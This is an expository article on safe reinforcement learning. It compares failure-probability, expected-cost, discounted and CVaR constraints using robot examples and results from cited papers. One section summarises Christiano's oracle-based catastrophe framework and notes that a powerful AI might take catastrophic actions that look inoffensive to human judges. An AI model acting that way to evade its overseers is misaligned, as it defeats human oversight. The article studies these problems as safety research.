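| Shifts | Policy C, p = 0.001 | Policy B, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99.996% |

A robot that works one shift a day completes 1,000 shifts in less than three years, and a fleet of 100 such robots does so in ten days. To keep the probability of any fall in 1,000 shifts below 1%, the probability per shift must be about one in 100,000, a hundredth of policy C's. A claim that a policy is "99.9% safe" is therefore hard to interpret without the period and the number of robots it covers.

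These figures also depend on falls in different shifts being independent. Suppose instead that one robot in 1,000 has a faulty sensor and falls in every shift, while the others never fall. A robot picked at random then has a probability of 0.001 of falling in any given shift, and the same probability of falling at least once in 1,000 shifts. In general, if the probability of a fall in each shift is p, the probability of at least one fall in n shifts can be anywhere from p to np, or from p to 1 if np is greater than 1.

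The same arithmetic applies to the steps within an episode. If the steps were independent, a limit of 0.001 on the probability of failure at each step would allow a failure in 63% of 1,000-step episodes. A joint limit of 0.001, which covers the whole episode, is therefore much stricter.

*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) explains that engineers have traditionally used Boole's inequality to convert a joint limit into per-step limits. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a joint tolerance of 0.01 over 1,000 steps holds if the probability at each step is at most 0.00001. The per-step limits can be needlessly strict when unsafe steps come in clusters. If a robot enters F in one episode in 1,000 and then spends 100 steps there, its joint failure probability is 0.001,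 but its per-step probabilities add up to 0.1.

Over an infinite horizon, the limit may be impossible to meet. If the probability of a fall in the next shift never drops below some positive number, the robot will eventually fall with probability 1. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) restricts its definition to a finite horizon because its model allows random disturbances of any size. Joint limits over an infinite horizon have received much less study. The learning methods reviewed in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control* either assume that no violation occurs after a known time step or use Boole's inequality.

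Discounting also shortens the period, though less visibly. In Geibel and Wysotzki's discounted version of risk, a failure at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1, so the result is never higher than the true risk. They point out that it can be read as the ordinary probability of failure in a task that may stop after any step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, such a task lasts only 100 steps on average. They suggest learning with the discounted risk, which makes training more stable, and checking the undiscounted risk against the threshold. In the grid world, this led to the same policy as before.

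### Choosing the failure set

The designer must specify F before these probabilities can be defined. For machines, engineers can often base F on physical limits, such as the highest level in a tank or the pressure a vessel can withstand. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) instead call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a fixed threshold.

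A controller that reacts only when the system reaches a physical limit may react too late. Hans and colleagues simulated a gas turbine. Burning more fuel produces more power but also makes the turbine hum, and heavy humming damages it. At each step, the controller can change the fuel setting, which lies between 0 and 1, by at most 0.05. The humming is then multiplied by twice the new setting, subject to a small minimum, so it grows whenever the setting is above 0.5.

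Suppose that the fuel setting is 0.95 and the humming is 1. The reward is then about 3.6, three times the optimal policy's average and far above the fatal threshold of −1. But even if the controller reduces the fuel as fast as it can, the humming climbs to about 10 within five steps and the reward drops to about −2.2. Hans and colleagues call such a state "supercritical", meaning that no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids a fatal transition from there.

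*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. States like this, where failure is inevitable, are usually harder to identify than the failures themselves because the designer has to know how the system moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that once failure is inevitable, it occurs within a fixed number of steps. A planner that looks at least that far ahead can then detect these states from the failures it predicts, so the designer has to specify only the failures.

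Adding such states to F does not change a policy's failure probability over a long enough period, because an agent that enters one of them eventually reaches the original F. It does change the probability when an episode may stop before the agent gets there. If the record ends with the car one metre from the curb, an evaluator who counts only collisions will classify the episode as safe.

If random disturbances can be of any size, no state guarantees that the agent can avoid failure, so every state would be supercritical. Eisele and colleagues therefore call a state viable if some policy can keep the agent out of F for the next T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Treating all other states as failures would change the measured risk. For example, if half of all skids end in a crash and there are no other crashes, an evaluator who counts every skid as a failure will report twice the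 actual risk.

Eisele and colleagues also treat situations as unsafe when the agent's learned model of the environment is unreliable, so the agent avoids them. This forbidden region shrinks as the agent collects data. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged robot walk, the method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods.

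### Being able to return

In one sense of "safe" in the list by Gu and colleagues, an agent's errors must be reversible. This sense comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), which gives the example of a skier who avoids a valley with no lift back up. In the paper's definition, an agent leaves home to explore and its operator recalls it at a random time. The exploration policy is safe if there is a return policy that then brings the agent home with at least a required probability.

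Moldovan and Abbeel's probability of return accounts for both chance and the agent's ignorance of its surroundings. In one of their examples, the agent has two equally likely maps, and the way back leads through a different place on each. Both maps have a way back, but the agent does not know which map is correct, so going out is unsafe. They therefore require a single return policy that is reliable enough across all the maps the agent considers possible.

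They also argue that safety belongs to policies and not to states or actions. In another of their examples, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, but one keeps a return probability of 0.8 while the other is certain to end in a trap. Safety therefore depends on how often the agent takes a risky step as well as where it takes it. This is a good argument against defining safety as the avoidance of forbidden states and actions. It is weaker against a limit on failure probability, because F could contain only the trap, and the probability of entering the trap depends on the whole policy.

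Deciding whether any safe policy exists in this sense is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the requirement with a stricter one that an algorithm can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using terrain data from orbit. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave.

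| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned little. It learned more than twice as much under even the strictest requirement in the table, so safety and performance did not conflict here, at least up to a point. A requirement of 1 would have been impossible to meet.

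The ability to return is a sensible safety criterion for a rover, whose main danger is getting stuck, but it does not rule out harm to others. A warehouse robot can injure someone and still drive back to its charging station. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the ability to return with a separate safety limit. Its agent, also a rover in the experiments, starts from a few situations known to be safe. It tries an action only if there is good reason to believe the action satisfies the limit, and it keeps a way back.

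Some failures cannot be identified from any single state. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle exceeding a limit on its average speed over some period, and labels whole or partial trajectories, rather than states, as safe or unsafe. A designer could instead add the running average to the state, but this requires knowing in advance which features of the past will matter.

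### Catastrophe as a bad decision

A person who looks at a complete record can judge the agent's conduct as well as its result. The AI researcher Paul Christiano builds a definition on this in *Learning with catastrophes* (2019, first published in 2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

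In Christiano's model, each episode produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions, together with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic. The oracle might be a quality analyst who reads transcripts. It can also judge invented transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the real world. Once the agent is acting, there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as complete failure. Christiano measures an algorithm's performance by the probability of catastrophic failure and by the total reward if there is no such failure. As with the objective of Schmid and colleagues, anything an agent saves by failing does not count toward the second measure.

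The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that we have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Suppose a shelf collapses and pushes the warehouse robot down the stairs. This is a failure under Geibel's definition, because the robot has entered F, but not a catastrophe under Christiano's, because the robot made no bad decision. Training may include a search for situations in which the agent behaves catastrophically, and without the condition on observations, that search could keep producing inputs that no real robot would receive.

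Christiano also assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented on the post that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate and the oracle evaluates only outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. No policy is safe in every such environment, so the problem has no solution. Shah concluded that one must either restrict what the environment can do or have the oracle evaluate the agent's actions too.

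Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that the post already takes the second approach, since the oracle sees actions and looks for a bad decision. Shah agreed but thought this changed the goal, because an agent trained this way would avoid only the catastrophes it could have foreseen, whereas the post seemed to promise that it would avoid all of them. As a reason to accept the weaker goal, rmoehn suggested that an agent responsible for preventing every catastrophe would spend much of its effort on precautions and neglect its task. They eventually agreed that the oracle has to decide when an agent is accountable, and that the post does not explain how.

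Shah's argument does not affect Geibel's definition, although that definition is based only on outcomes. A Markov decision process has fixed transition probabilities, which restrict the environment as Shah requires, and a tolerance above zero allows for bad luck. However, the failure probability holds only for that environment. If the owner moves the robot to a warehouse with steeper ramps, the old figure no longer applies. Christiano's requirement covers every environment, but it depends on someone's judgement of what the agent should have known.

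Judging whether an action is catastrophic may be harder than reading a tank level. Christiano notes that a powerful AI system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a person, and proposes that the judge be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the system in training. With such a judge, a failure set loses much of its appeal, which was that an engineer could write it down in advance and anyone could check whether the agent had entered it.

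### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

The label has only two values, whoever applies it. A tank that rises slightly above its limit and one that floods the building each count as one failure. Only the first failure counts, so the constraint doesn't penalize an agent for any harm it causes afterward. Severity can therefore be considered only when choosing which states belong to F, and changing that choice can change which policy is safest.

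Gu and colleagues include a version in which an episode fails if its total cost exceeds a limit. The second row below shows this version for the warehouse robot with a limit of 10. In the third row, any contact counts as a failure.

| An episode fails if | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the robot falls | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| its cost exceeds 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| the robot bumps into something or falls | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

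Policy A is the safest in the first row, policy C in the second and policy B in the third. The choice of F can therefore favour any of the three, just as the cost assigned to a fall could under the limit on expected cost.

Using several failure sets, each with its own tolerance, can recover some of the lost detail. Moldovan and Abbeel's method allows any number of constraints at different levels, so an owner could permit a damaged shelf in one shift in 20 and a fall in one shift in 100,000. Within each set, every failure still counts the same. A robot that falls onto an empty landing and one that falls onto a person count as equally unsafe unless the designer put the two falls in separate sets beforehand.

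## When the two limits coincide and when they differ

Whether a limit on expected cost is equivalent to a limit on failure probability depends on how cost is defined. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, assign a cost once, when the agent first enters the failure set F, and prove that the two limits are the same constraint. Two other papers assign a cost for every step the agent spends in F. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that the limits are not equivalent, and Chen and colleagues prove that one can be strictly tighter than the other.

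### One charge per failure

Suppose the cost is 1 on the step at which the agent first enters F and 0 on every other step, with no discounting. A first entry can happen only once, so the episode cost C is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it does not. Its mean is

E[C] = 0 × P(no failure) + 1 × P(failure) = P(failure).

A limit of δ on this expected cost therefore allows the same policies as a limit of δ on the failure probability. Geibel and Wysotzki used this identity in 2005 to learn risk with methods designed for expected reward. For the warehouse robot, assigning a cost of 1 to a fall and 0 to a bump changes the expected costs of policies A, B and C from 20, 1 and 5.1 to 0, 0.01 and 0.001, which are their failure probabilities. The cost of a fall need not be 1. If a fall costs 100 and nothing else has a cost, limiting the expected cost to 25 limits the probability of a fall to 0.25.

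The cost in a Markov decision process can depend only on the current state and action, but whether an entry into F is the first depends on the past. Wagener and colleagues assume that the agent never leaves F and earns no reward there. They model F as two states. The agent spends one step in the first, at a cost of 1, then stays in the second forever at no cost. This suits failures that the agent can't undo, such as a robot falling down a stairwell. If the agent can leave F, as a car can slow down after breaking a speed limit, the designer has to end the episode at the first violation or add a flag to the state that records it. A policy with access to the flag may behave differently after it has failed, because the constraint doesn't penalise further violations.

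The identity also simplifies a problem that Chen and colleagues raise. They suggest that researchers usually limit expected cost because no formula was available for the gradient of a failure probability, and they derive one. Let G be 1 if the whole episode is safe and 0 otherwise. Their formula is

∇P(safe) = E[G Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

The ordinary policy gradient, applied to the first-entry cost, gives

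∇P(failure) = E[(1 − G) Σ_{t<τ} ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where τ is the step of first entry. The two expressions add up to zero, as they must, because ∇log π averages to zero over the actions available in any state. They differ as estimates, however. An algorithm that uses the formula for P(safe) learns only from safe episodes, and one that uses the formula for P(failure) learns only from failed ones. When failures are rare, the estimate from failed episodes is usually less noisy, because most episodes contribute exactly zero instead of a random term that cancels out only on average.

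An agent that is told only whether each episode failed gets little information. Possibly for this reason, directly constraining the probability of failure tended to stall learning in the experiments for *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, so the robots trained with a penalty for every unsafe step instead.

### A charge for every unsafe step

Let N be the number of steps the agent spends in F during an episode. An episode that fails has N ≥ 1, and one that does not has N = 0. Averaging over episodes gives

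P(failure) ≤ E[N].

This is Boole's inequality again, with the sum of the per-step probabilities written as an expected cost. Wachi and colleagues credit Ono, Pavone and colleagues with using it in 2015, in work on robotic space exploration, to replace a joint chance constraint with one that adds up over time steps. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to learned policies. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the failure probability is also at most δ, so the designer can guarantee a limit on that probability with an algorithm that handles only expected costs.

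Like limits on each step, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps is needlessly strict when unsafe steps come in clusters. The expected number equals the failure probability multiplied by m, the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that fails. If a policy enters the unsafe set F in 1% of episodes and spends 50 steps there each time, its failure probability is 0.01 but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5. With both limits set at δ = 0.01, the policy just meets the limit on probability but exceeds the limit on the expected number by a factor of 50. To meet the second limit without shortening its visits to F, it could fail in at most one episode in 5,000.

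A policy can meet a limit on the expected number of steps in the failure states F by entering F less often or by leaving sooner, so this measure can rank policies differently from the probability of failure. For example, a policy that enters F in 1% of episodes and stays for 50 steps has an expected count of 0.5, while one that enters F in 10% of episodes but leaves after two steps has an expected count of 0.2. The second policy is safer by expected count, although it fails ten times as often. That ranking suits harms that grow with exposure, such as overheating, but not a collision with a pedestrian.

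The two measures agree when failure ends the episode, because each failed episode then has exactly one unsafe step (m = 1). They disagree most when failure is permanent but the episode continues. In an episode of 1,000 steps, a robot that falls at step 10 and stays down has 991 unsafe steps, while one that falls at step 990 has 11. The early fall therefore has about 90 times the cost, though the injury may be the same.

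### Budgets too large to limit the probability

If the budget allows an average of 1 or more unsafe steps per episode, Boole's inequality gives no useful limit on the failure probability, since no probability exceeds 1. A policy with exactly one unsafe step in every episode meets the benchmark budget of 25, yet its failure probability is 1. In episodes of 1,000 steps, an average of 25 unsafe steps is compatible with any failure probability from 0.025 to 1. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.05 using Boole's inequality, the budget would have to be 0.05, or 1/500 of the benchmark budget.

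For a designer who counts an episode as failed when its total cost is high, the relevant result is Markov's inequality. Because costs are non-negative, episodes that cost at least k contribute at least k × P(C ≥ k) to the mean, so

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

A budget of 25 therefore limits the probability of an episode costing 100 or more to 0.25. The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound, because the robot that drove fast in every fourth shift reaches 0.25 exactly. With k = 25 the bound is 1, so the budget does not limit how often an episode costs 25 or more. Limiting the probability of an episode costing 100 or more to 0.01 would require a budget of 1.

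Conversely, a limit of δ on P(C ≥ k) constrains the expected cost only if the cost has a maximum M, in which case E[C] is at most k + δM.

### How much reward the strict count gives up

A designer who wants a failure probability of at most δ can thus limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ and accept some loss of reward. Chen and colleagues bound this loss. Let n be the number of time steps in an episode, and consider three constraints:

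- strict count: E[N] ≤ δ
- probability: P(failure) ≤ δ
- loose count: E[N] ≤ nδ.

Every policy that satisfies the strict count satisfies the probability limit, by Boole's inequality. Every policy that satisfies the probability limit satisfies the loose count, because a failed episode has at most n unsafe steps. The best attainable rewards therefore satisfy R_strict ≤ R_prob ≤ R_loose.

It remains to compare the two counts. If the agent can use any policy, the best attainable reward is a concave function of the permitted share of unsafe steps, for the reason given in the section on expected cost. Its slope at the strict limit is the optimal multiplier λ. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and moving from the strict count to the loose one raises the permitted share from δ/n to δ. Hence

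R_strict ≤ R_prob ≤ R_strict + λδ(n − 1)/n.

Suppose a delivery robot starts each 100-step episode at a fork. It can take the long route and deliver 4 parcels safely, or take the shortcut and deliver 10 but spend 50 steps in a pedestrian-only area, which the designer counts as F. The robot may choose its route at random, and δ = 0.05.

| Constraint | Share of episodes using the shortcut | Failure probability | Average parcels |
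|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count, E[N] ≤ 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 4.006 |
| Probability, P(failure) ≤ 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| Loose count, E[N] ≤ 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Taking the shortcut adds 6 parcels and makes half of the steps unsafe, so λ = 12. By the theorem, the best reward under the probability limit is at most 4.006 + 12 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.6 parcels. The actual best is 4.3, so the strict count loses about half as much reward as the bound allows.

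The theorem gives an upper bound on the loss but does not show that any loss occurs. If no failed episode has more than one unsafe step, the strict count and the probability limit allow the same policies. For long episodes the bound is close to λδ, but a small δ does not guarantee a small bound, because λ depends on δ. λ measures how much reward the agent could gain from a slightly looser limit, and this may increase as the limit tightens, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. At δ = 0, all three constraints are the same.

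The same quantity, λδ(n − 1)/n, bounds the duality gap of the problem with the probability limit. The gap arises because the policies in the theorem depend only on the current state, not on whether the agent has already failed. If the state also includes the first-entry flag and the time step, the failure probability becomes an ordinary expected cost, and the gap is zero under the usual condition that some policy keeps the failure probability strictly below the limit.

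### Optimal policies and trained ones

The theorem compares the best policies under each constraint, but training may not find them. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing it in a navigation task where an agent has 20 steps to reach a goal without touching any of five obstacles. They trained policies with a range of fixed weights on safety, rewarding either each safe step or the probability of a wholly safe episode. They then ran each policy for 500 episodes. At the same share of safe episodes, the policies trained on the probability of a safe episode generally earned more. The result was similar with one large obstacle, 100 steps and a less flexible policy.

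Their other experiments are harder to interpret. A simulated lunar lander had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the episode, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Without a constraint, 84.3% of episodes were safe. A constraint on the count raised this to 89.0%, and one on the probability raised it to 93.3% or 95.3%, depending on how the algorithm estimated the gradient. But any policy that met the strict limit on the count would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the training either missed that limit or used a looser one.

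The paper also gives results for two navigation tasks from Safety Gym.

| Task | Constraint | Average return | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | none | 14.79 | 80.59% |
| PointGoal1 | count | 5.63 | 89.39% |
| PointGoal1 | probability | 6.76 | 94.30% |
| CarGoal1 | none | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| CarGoal1 | count | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| CarGoal1 | probability | 14.62 | 99.06% |

Chen and colleagues use their theorem to explain the advantage of the probability constraint, but the theorem does not predict this pattern. A policy under the strict count should earn less because it is more cautious, but the policies trained on the count earned less and were also less safe. The difference must come at least partly from the training, which also used different algorithms for the two constraints. On PointGoal1, the difference in return is small compared with the standard deviations of about 6.

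A later study, *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024), found that training on the probability directly can do much worse. Chen and Paternain trained two simulated vehicles, a ball and a car, on three tasks with 200-step episodes and a target of 95% safe episodes. They compared three ways of rewarding safety: a bonus for each safe step, a bonus for each step that completed a run of six safe steps, and a bonus only for a wholly safe episode. Each cell below gives the average return, followed by the share of safe episodes.

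| Task | Each safe step | Six safe steps in a row | Whole episode safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.84; 0.60 | 379.93; 0.87 | 3.14; 0.61 |
| Car, run | 240.69; 0.56 | 230.29; 0.88 | 71.16; 0.87 |
| Ball, circle | 103.30; 0.63 | 142.89; 0.84 | 18.05; 0.81 |
| Car, circle | 54.94; 0.75 | 63.69; 0.82 | 26.88; 0.96 |
| Ball, reach | 0.93; 0.66 | 1.48; 0.80 | −0.66; 0.76 |
| Car, reach | 1.18; 0.89 | 1.69; 0.88 | 0.01; 0.97 |

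Rewarding only wholly safe episodes produced the lowest return in all six tasks. It was safer than rewarding each safe step, but on the ball's running task it lost nearly all of the return for a gain of one percentage point in safety. Chen and Paternain attribute the poor results to noise in the gradient estimate, which depends on the whole episode. Only two of the 18 results reach the 95% target, both from rewarding wholly safe episodes. The six-step bonus produced higher return and greater safety than the single-step bonus in four of the six tasks.

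They describe the six-step version as falling between the count and the probability. Used as a constraint, it limits the expected number of six-step windows that contain an unsafe step. If this number is at most δ, so is the failure probability. But a single unsafe step in the middle of an episode falls within six windows, so for isolated violations this limit is six times as strict as a limit on the count. This matters little in the experiments, because the algorithm adjusts the size of the bonus according to the share of wholly safe episodes. It therefore still targets the failure probability, and the window changes only the signal the agent learns from.

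### The effect of discounting

The identity between expected cost and failure probability assumed no discounting. With a discount factor γ, a first entry into a failure state at step τ adds γ^τ to the cost instead of 1. Wagener and colleagues prove that the expected cost then equals the probability of failing before a random stopping time. Geibel and Wysotzki interpret their discounted risk the same way. Wagener and colleagues define their chance constraint over the same random period, so their equivalence is exact, but it does not apply to the probability of failing within a fixed episode or over the agent's lifetime.

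At γ = 0.99, a failure at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004, so a policy that failed at that step in every episode would satisfy a tolerance of 0.001 on the discounted failure probability. To be sure that the true failure probability over H steps is at most δ, the designer has to limit the discounted probability to γ^H × δ.

Paternain and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the count. If the discounted expected number of unsafe steps is at most γ^T × δ, the agent stays safe up to time T with probability at least 1 − δ. The guarantee does not cover steps after time T. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the permitted discounted count is about 0.018 when T is 100, and about 0.000002 when T is 1,000, which is practically a ban on unsafe steps.

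*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts from a more generous budget and calculates how much the guarantee weakens. It allows δ/n unsafe steps at each of the n time steps and discounts this allowance in the same way as the cost. Without discounting, this is the strict count. With discounting, the paper proves only that

P(failure) ≤ κδ,

where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over the steps k of the episode. The table gives the resulting guarantee for δ = 0.05.

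| γ | Steps | κ | Guaranteed limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.7 | 8.6% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 30 | none |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 2,300 | none |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 8.6% |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 5.3% |

As the paper notes, for a fixed episode length, the excess κδ − δ shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. But at a common setting such as γ = 0.99 with 1,000 steps, the bound κδ is about 115, so it does not limit the probability of failure. The paper corrects for this by dividing the allowance by κ, which restores the limit of δ but makes the allowance 2,300 times smaller in this case.

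The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the unsafe steps come at the end of the episode. In the paper's experiments, the policies were safer than the bound required, and a discount factor below 1 worked better. Still, the worst case is plausible because a discounted limit gives the agent an incentive to postpone unsafe steps. An evaluator can check for such postponement by recording when failures happen and measuring the undiscounted failure probability.

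### The survey's map of the constraints

Wachi and colleagues try to show how the seven constraints in their survey relate to one another. They say that one type of constraint "can be transformed" into another if, for each constraint of the first type, some constraint of the other type admits exactly the same policies. If the replacement admits only policies that the original also admits, they call it a conservative approximation. Some of their results hold as stated, but others need correction.

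The survey correctly treats a limit on expected time in unsafe states as a special case of a limit on expected total cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. It also claims that limits on the expected cost at each step can conservatively approximate a limit on failure probability. Its proof applies Boole's inequality to the limit on expected time in unsafe states with γ = 1, although the survey defines that limit only for γ below 1. When γ is below 1, the discounted version of the inequality can fail, as it does for a policy that always fails at step 1,000. A more direct proof avoids discounting. The designer chooses limits for the individual steps that add up to δ and requires the probability of being in F at each step to stay within that step's limit. By Boole's inequality, the probability of failure is then at most δ.

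The further claim that any limit on expected total cost can be transformed into limits on the expected cost at each step is false. The proof sets the limit for each step to the budget the policy is expected to have left at that point. This amount depends on the policy, but the survey's definition requires limits fixed in advance.

A two-step problem is a counterexample. At each step the agent chooses an action that costs 0 or 1, and its first choice does not affect the second step. The budget for the total is 1, so the agent may choose the costly action at either step but not at both. Fixed limits on each step cannot express this, because limits that permit the costly action at either step alone also permit it at both. Discounting does not help, since the discounted total for two costly actions, 1 + γ, still exceeds 1. The survey's parallel claim about limits that must hold with probability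 1 fails for the same reason, unless the designer adds the remaining budget to the state.

The survey also doesn't mention that the limit on failure probability can be written exactly as a limit on undiscounted expected total cost, once the state includes a flag for first entry into F. It describes the probability limit as quite challenging to solve directly and offers only the conservative approximation.

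## Quantiles and conditional value at risk

A limit on expected cost lets low-cost episodes offset disastrous ones, while a limit on failure probability counts every failure equally. Two measures from finance, value at risk and conditional value at risk, describe the upper tail of the distribution of C.

### Value at risk

The value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost that at most a fraction α of episodes exceed:

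VaR_α(C) = the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ α.

*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) labels VaR by the confidence level 1 − α, so its 99% VaR is the VaR at α = 0.01 here.

A limit on VaR is a chance constraint on the episode cost, because VaR_α(C) ≤ d exactly when P(C > d) ≤ α. If P(C > d) ≤ α, then VaR_α(C) is at most d, since it is the smallest z for which P(C > z) ≤ α. Conversely, if VaR_α(C) ≤ d, every episode that costs more than d also costs more than the VaR, and at most a fraction α of episodes do that. The chance constraint is the probability limit with δ = α, where an episode fails if its total cost exceeds d.

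At α = 0.01, the VaR is 20 for policy A, 0 for policy B and 5 for policy C. Policy B's VaR is 0 even though the robot falls in one shift out of 100, because no more than 1% of its shifts have any cost. It would still be 0 if a fall cost a million instead of 100. At α = 0.009, policy B's VaR rises to 100. VaR thus gives the cost at which the tail begins but doesn't measure how large the costs in the tail are.

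### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, describe it as a gold standard in banking regulation. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that it can be computed as

CVaR_α(C) = min over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

Raising z by a small amount raises the first term by that amount and lowers the second by P(C > z)/α times as much. The sum therefore falls as long as P(C > z) exceeds α, and reaches its minimum at z = VaR. This minimum is the tail average, because it equals the VaR plus the average amount by which costs in the worst fraction α of episodes exceed the VaR. For policy C at α = 0.01, the minimum is at z = 5 and equals 5 + 0.001 × 100/0.01 = 15.

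The formula gives the CVaR without requiring the VaR first. A portfolio's loss is linear in the amounts held, so the formula also makes minimizing its CVaR a convex problem, and a linear program if the losses come from a finite sample. The costs of a neural network policy are not linear or convex in the network's weights, so reinforcement learning can still use the formula but loses convexity's guarantee of finding the best solution.

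Under policy B, the worst tenth of shifts consists of the 1% with a fall and another 9% with zero cost. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is therefore (0.01 × 100 + 0.09 × 0)/0.1 = 10. The same calculation gives the following figures for the other policies.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 20 | 1 | 5.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 15 |
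| Failure probability | 0 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Policy C has the lowest CVaR at both levels, whereas policy B has the lowest mean cost and policy A has the lowest failure probability. CVaR equals the mean cost at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α approaches 0. Policy B has the lowest CVaR when α is above 0.18, policy C when α is between about 0.007 and 0.18, and policy A when α is below about 0.007. The designer's choice of α can therefore make any of the three policies rank as the safest, as could the choice of failure set and the cost assigned to a fall.

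A CVaR limit implies the VaR limit at the same α. If more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above d, then the worst fraction α all do, and their average cost, the CVaR, is also above d. A CVaR of at most d therefore guarantees that P(C > d) ≤ α. The converse is false, since policy B at α = 0.01 has a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of 100.

### Comparison with a limit on the mean

Costs are non-negative, so the mean is at least α times the CVaR, and

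CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves a version of this bound that allows for errors in a learned cost model. At α = 0.1, a mean of 25, the usual benchmark budget, allows a CVaR of up to 250. To guarantee a CVaR of at most 25 by limiting only the mean, the designer would have to reduce the budget to 2.5.

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) motivate *WCSAC*, an early algorithm with a CVaR limit, with a two-step task. Each move gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has a mean cost of 1.8, yet it exceeds the budget in 81% of episodes. The CVaR is only 2 at any α up to 0.81, however, which shows that the excess is small. A limit on VaR would not distinguish this policy from one that exceeded the budget by thousands.

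CVaR is still an average, so low costs can offset high ones within the tail. If a policy incurs a cost of L with probability p < α and zero cost otherwise, its CVaR is pL/α. At α = 0.1, a CVaR limit of 25 allows a cost of 2,500 in one episode out of 1,000 if the other 99 episodes in the worst tenth have zero cost.

### All-or-nothing failures

Suppose the only possible harm is a single failure with probability p, at a cost of 1. If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of episodes consists entirely of failures and the CVaR is 1. If p is smaller, failures make up a share p/α of the tail. Hence

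CVaR_α(C) = min(1, p/α).

For a limit d below 1, requiring CVaR_α(C) ≤ d is equivalent to requiring p ≤ αd. A limit of 0.05 at α = 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 at α = 0.01 both restrict the failure probability to at most 0.005. In this case CVaR only rescales the probability limit, so a designer could simply state that limit directly.

CVaR adds information to the probability of failure when failures differ in severity. Suppose two robots each fall in 1% of shifts, one onto cardboard at a cost of 20 and the other onto concrete at a cost of 100. Their failure probabilities are equal, but their CVaRs at α = 0.01 are 20 and 100. But to use CVaR this way, the designer must assign a cost to each kind of fall, which Geibel and Wysotzki introduced the probability limit to avoid.

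### Adding risks together

CVaR is popular partly because it is coherent, meaning that it meets a short list of requirements for a sensible risk measure. One requirement is that if a policy always costs at least as much as another, its measured risk must not be lower. VaR can violate only subadditivity, which requires that the risk of two costs added together not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

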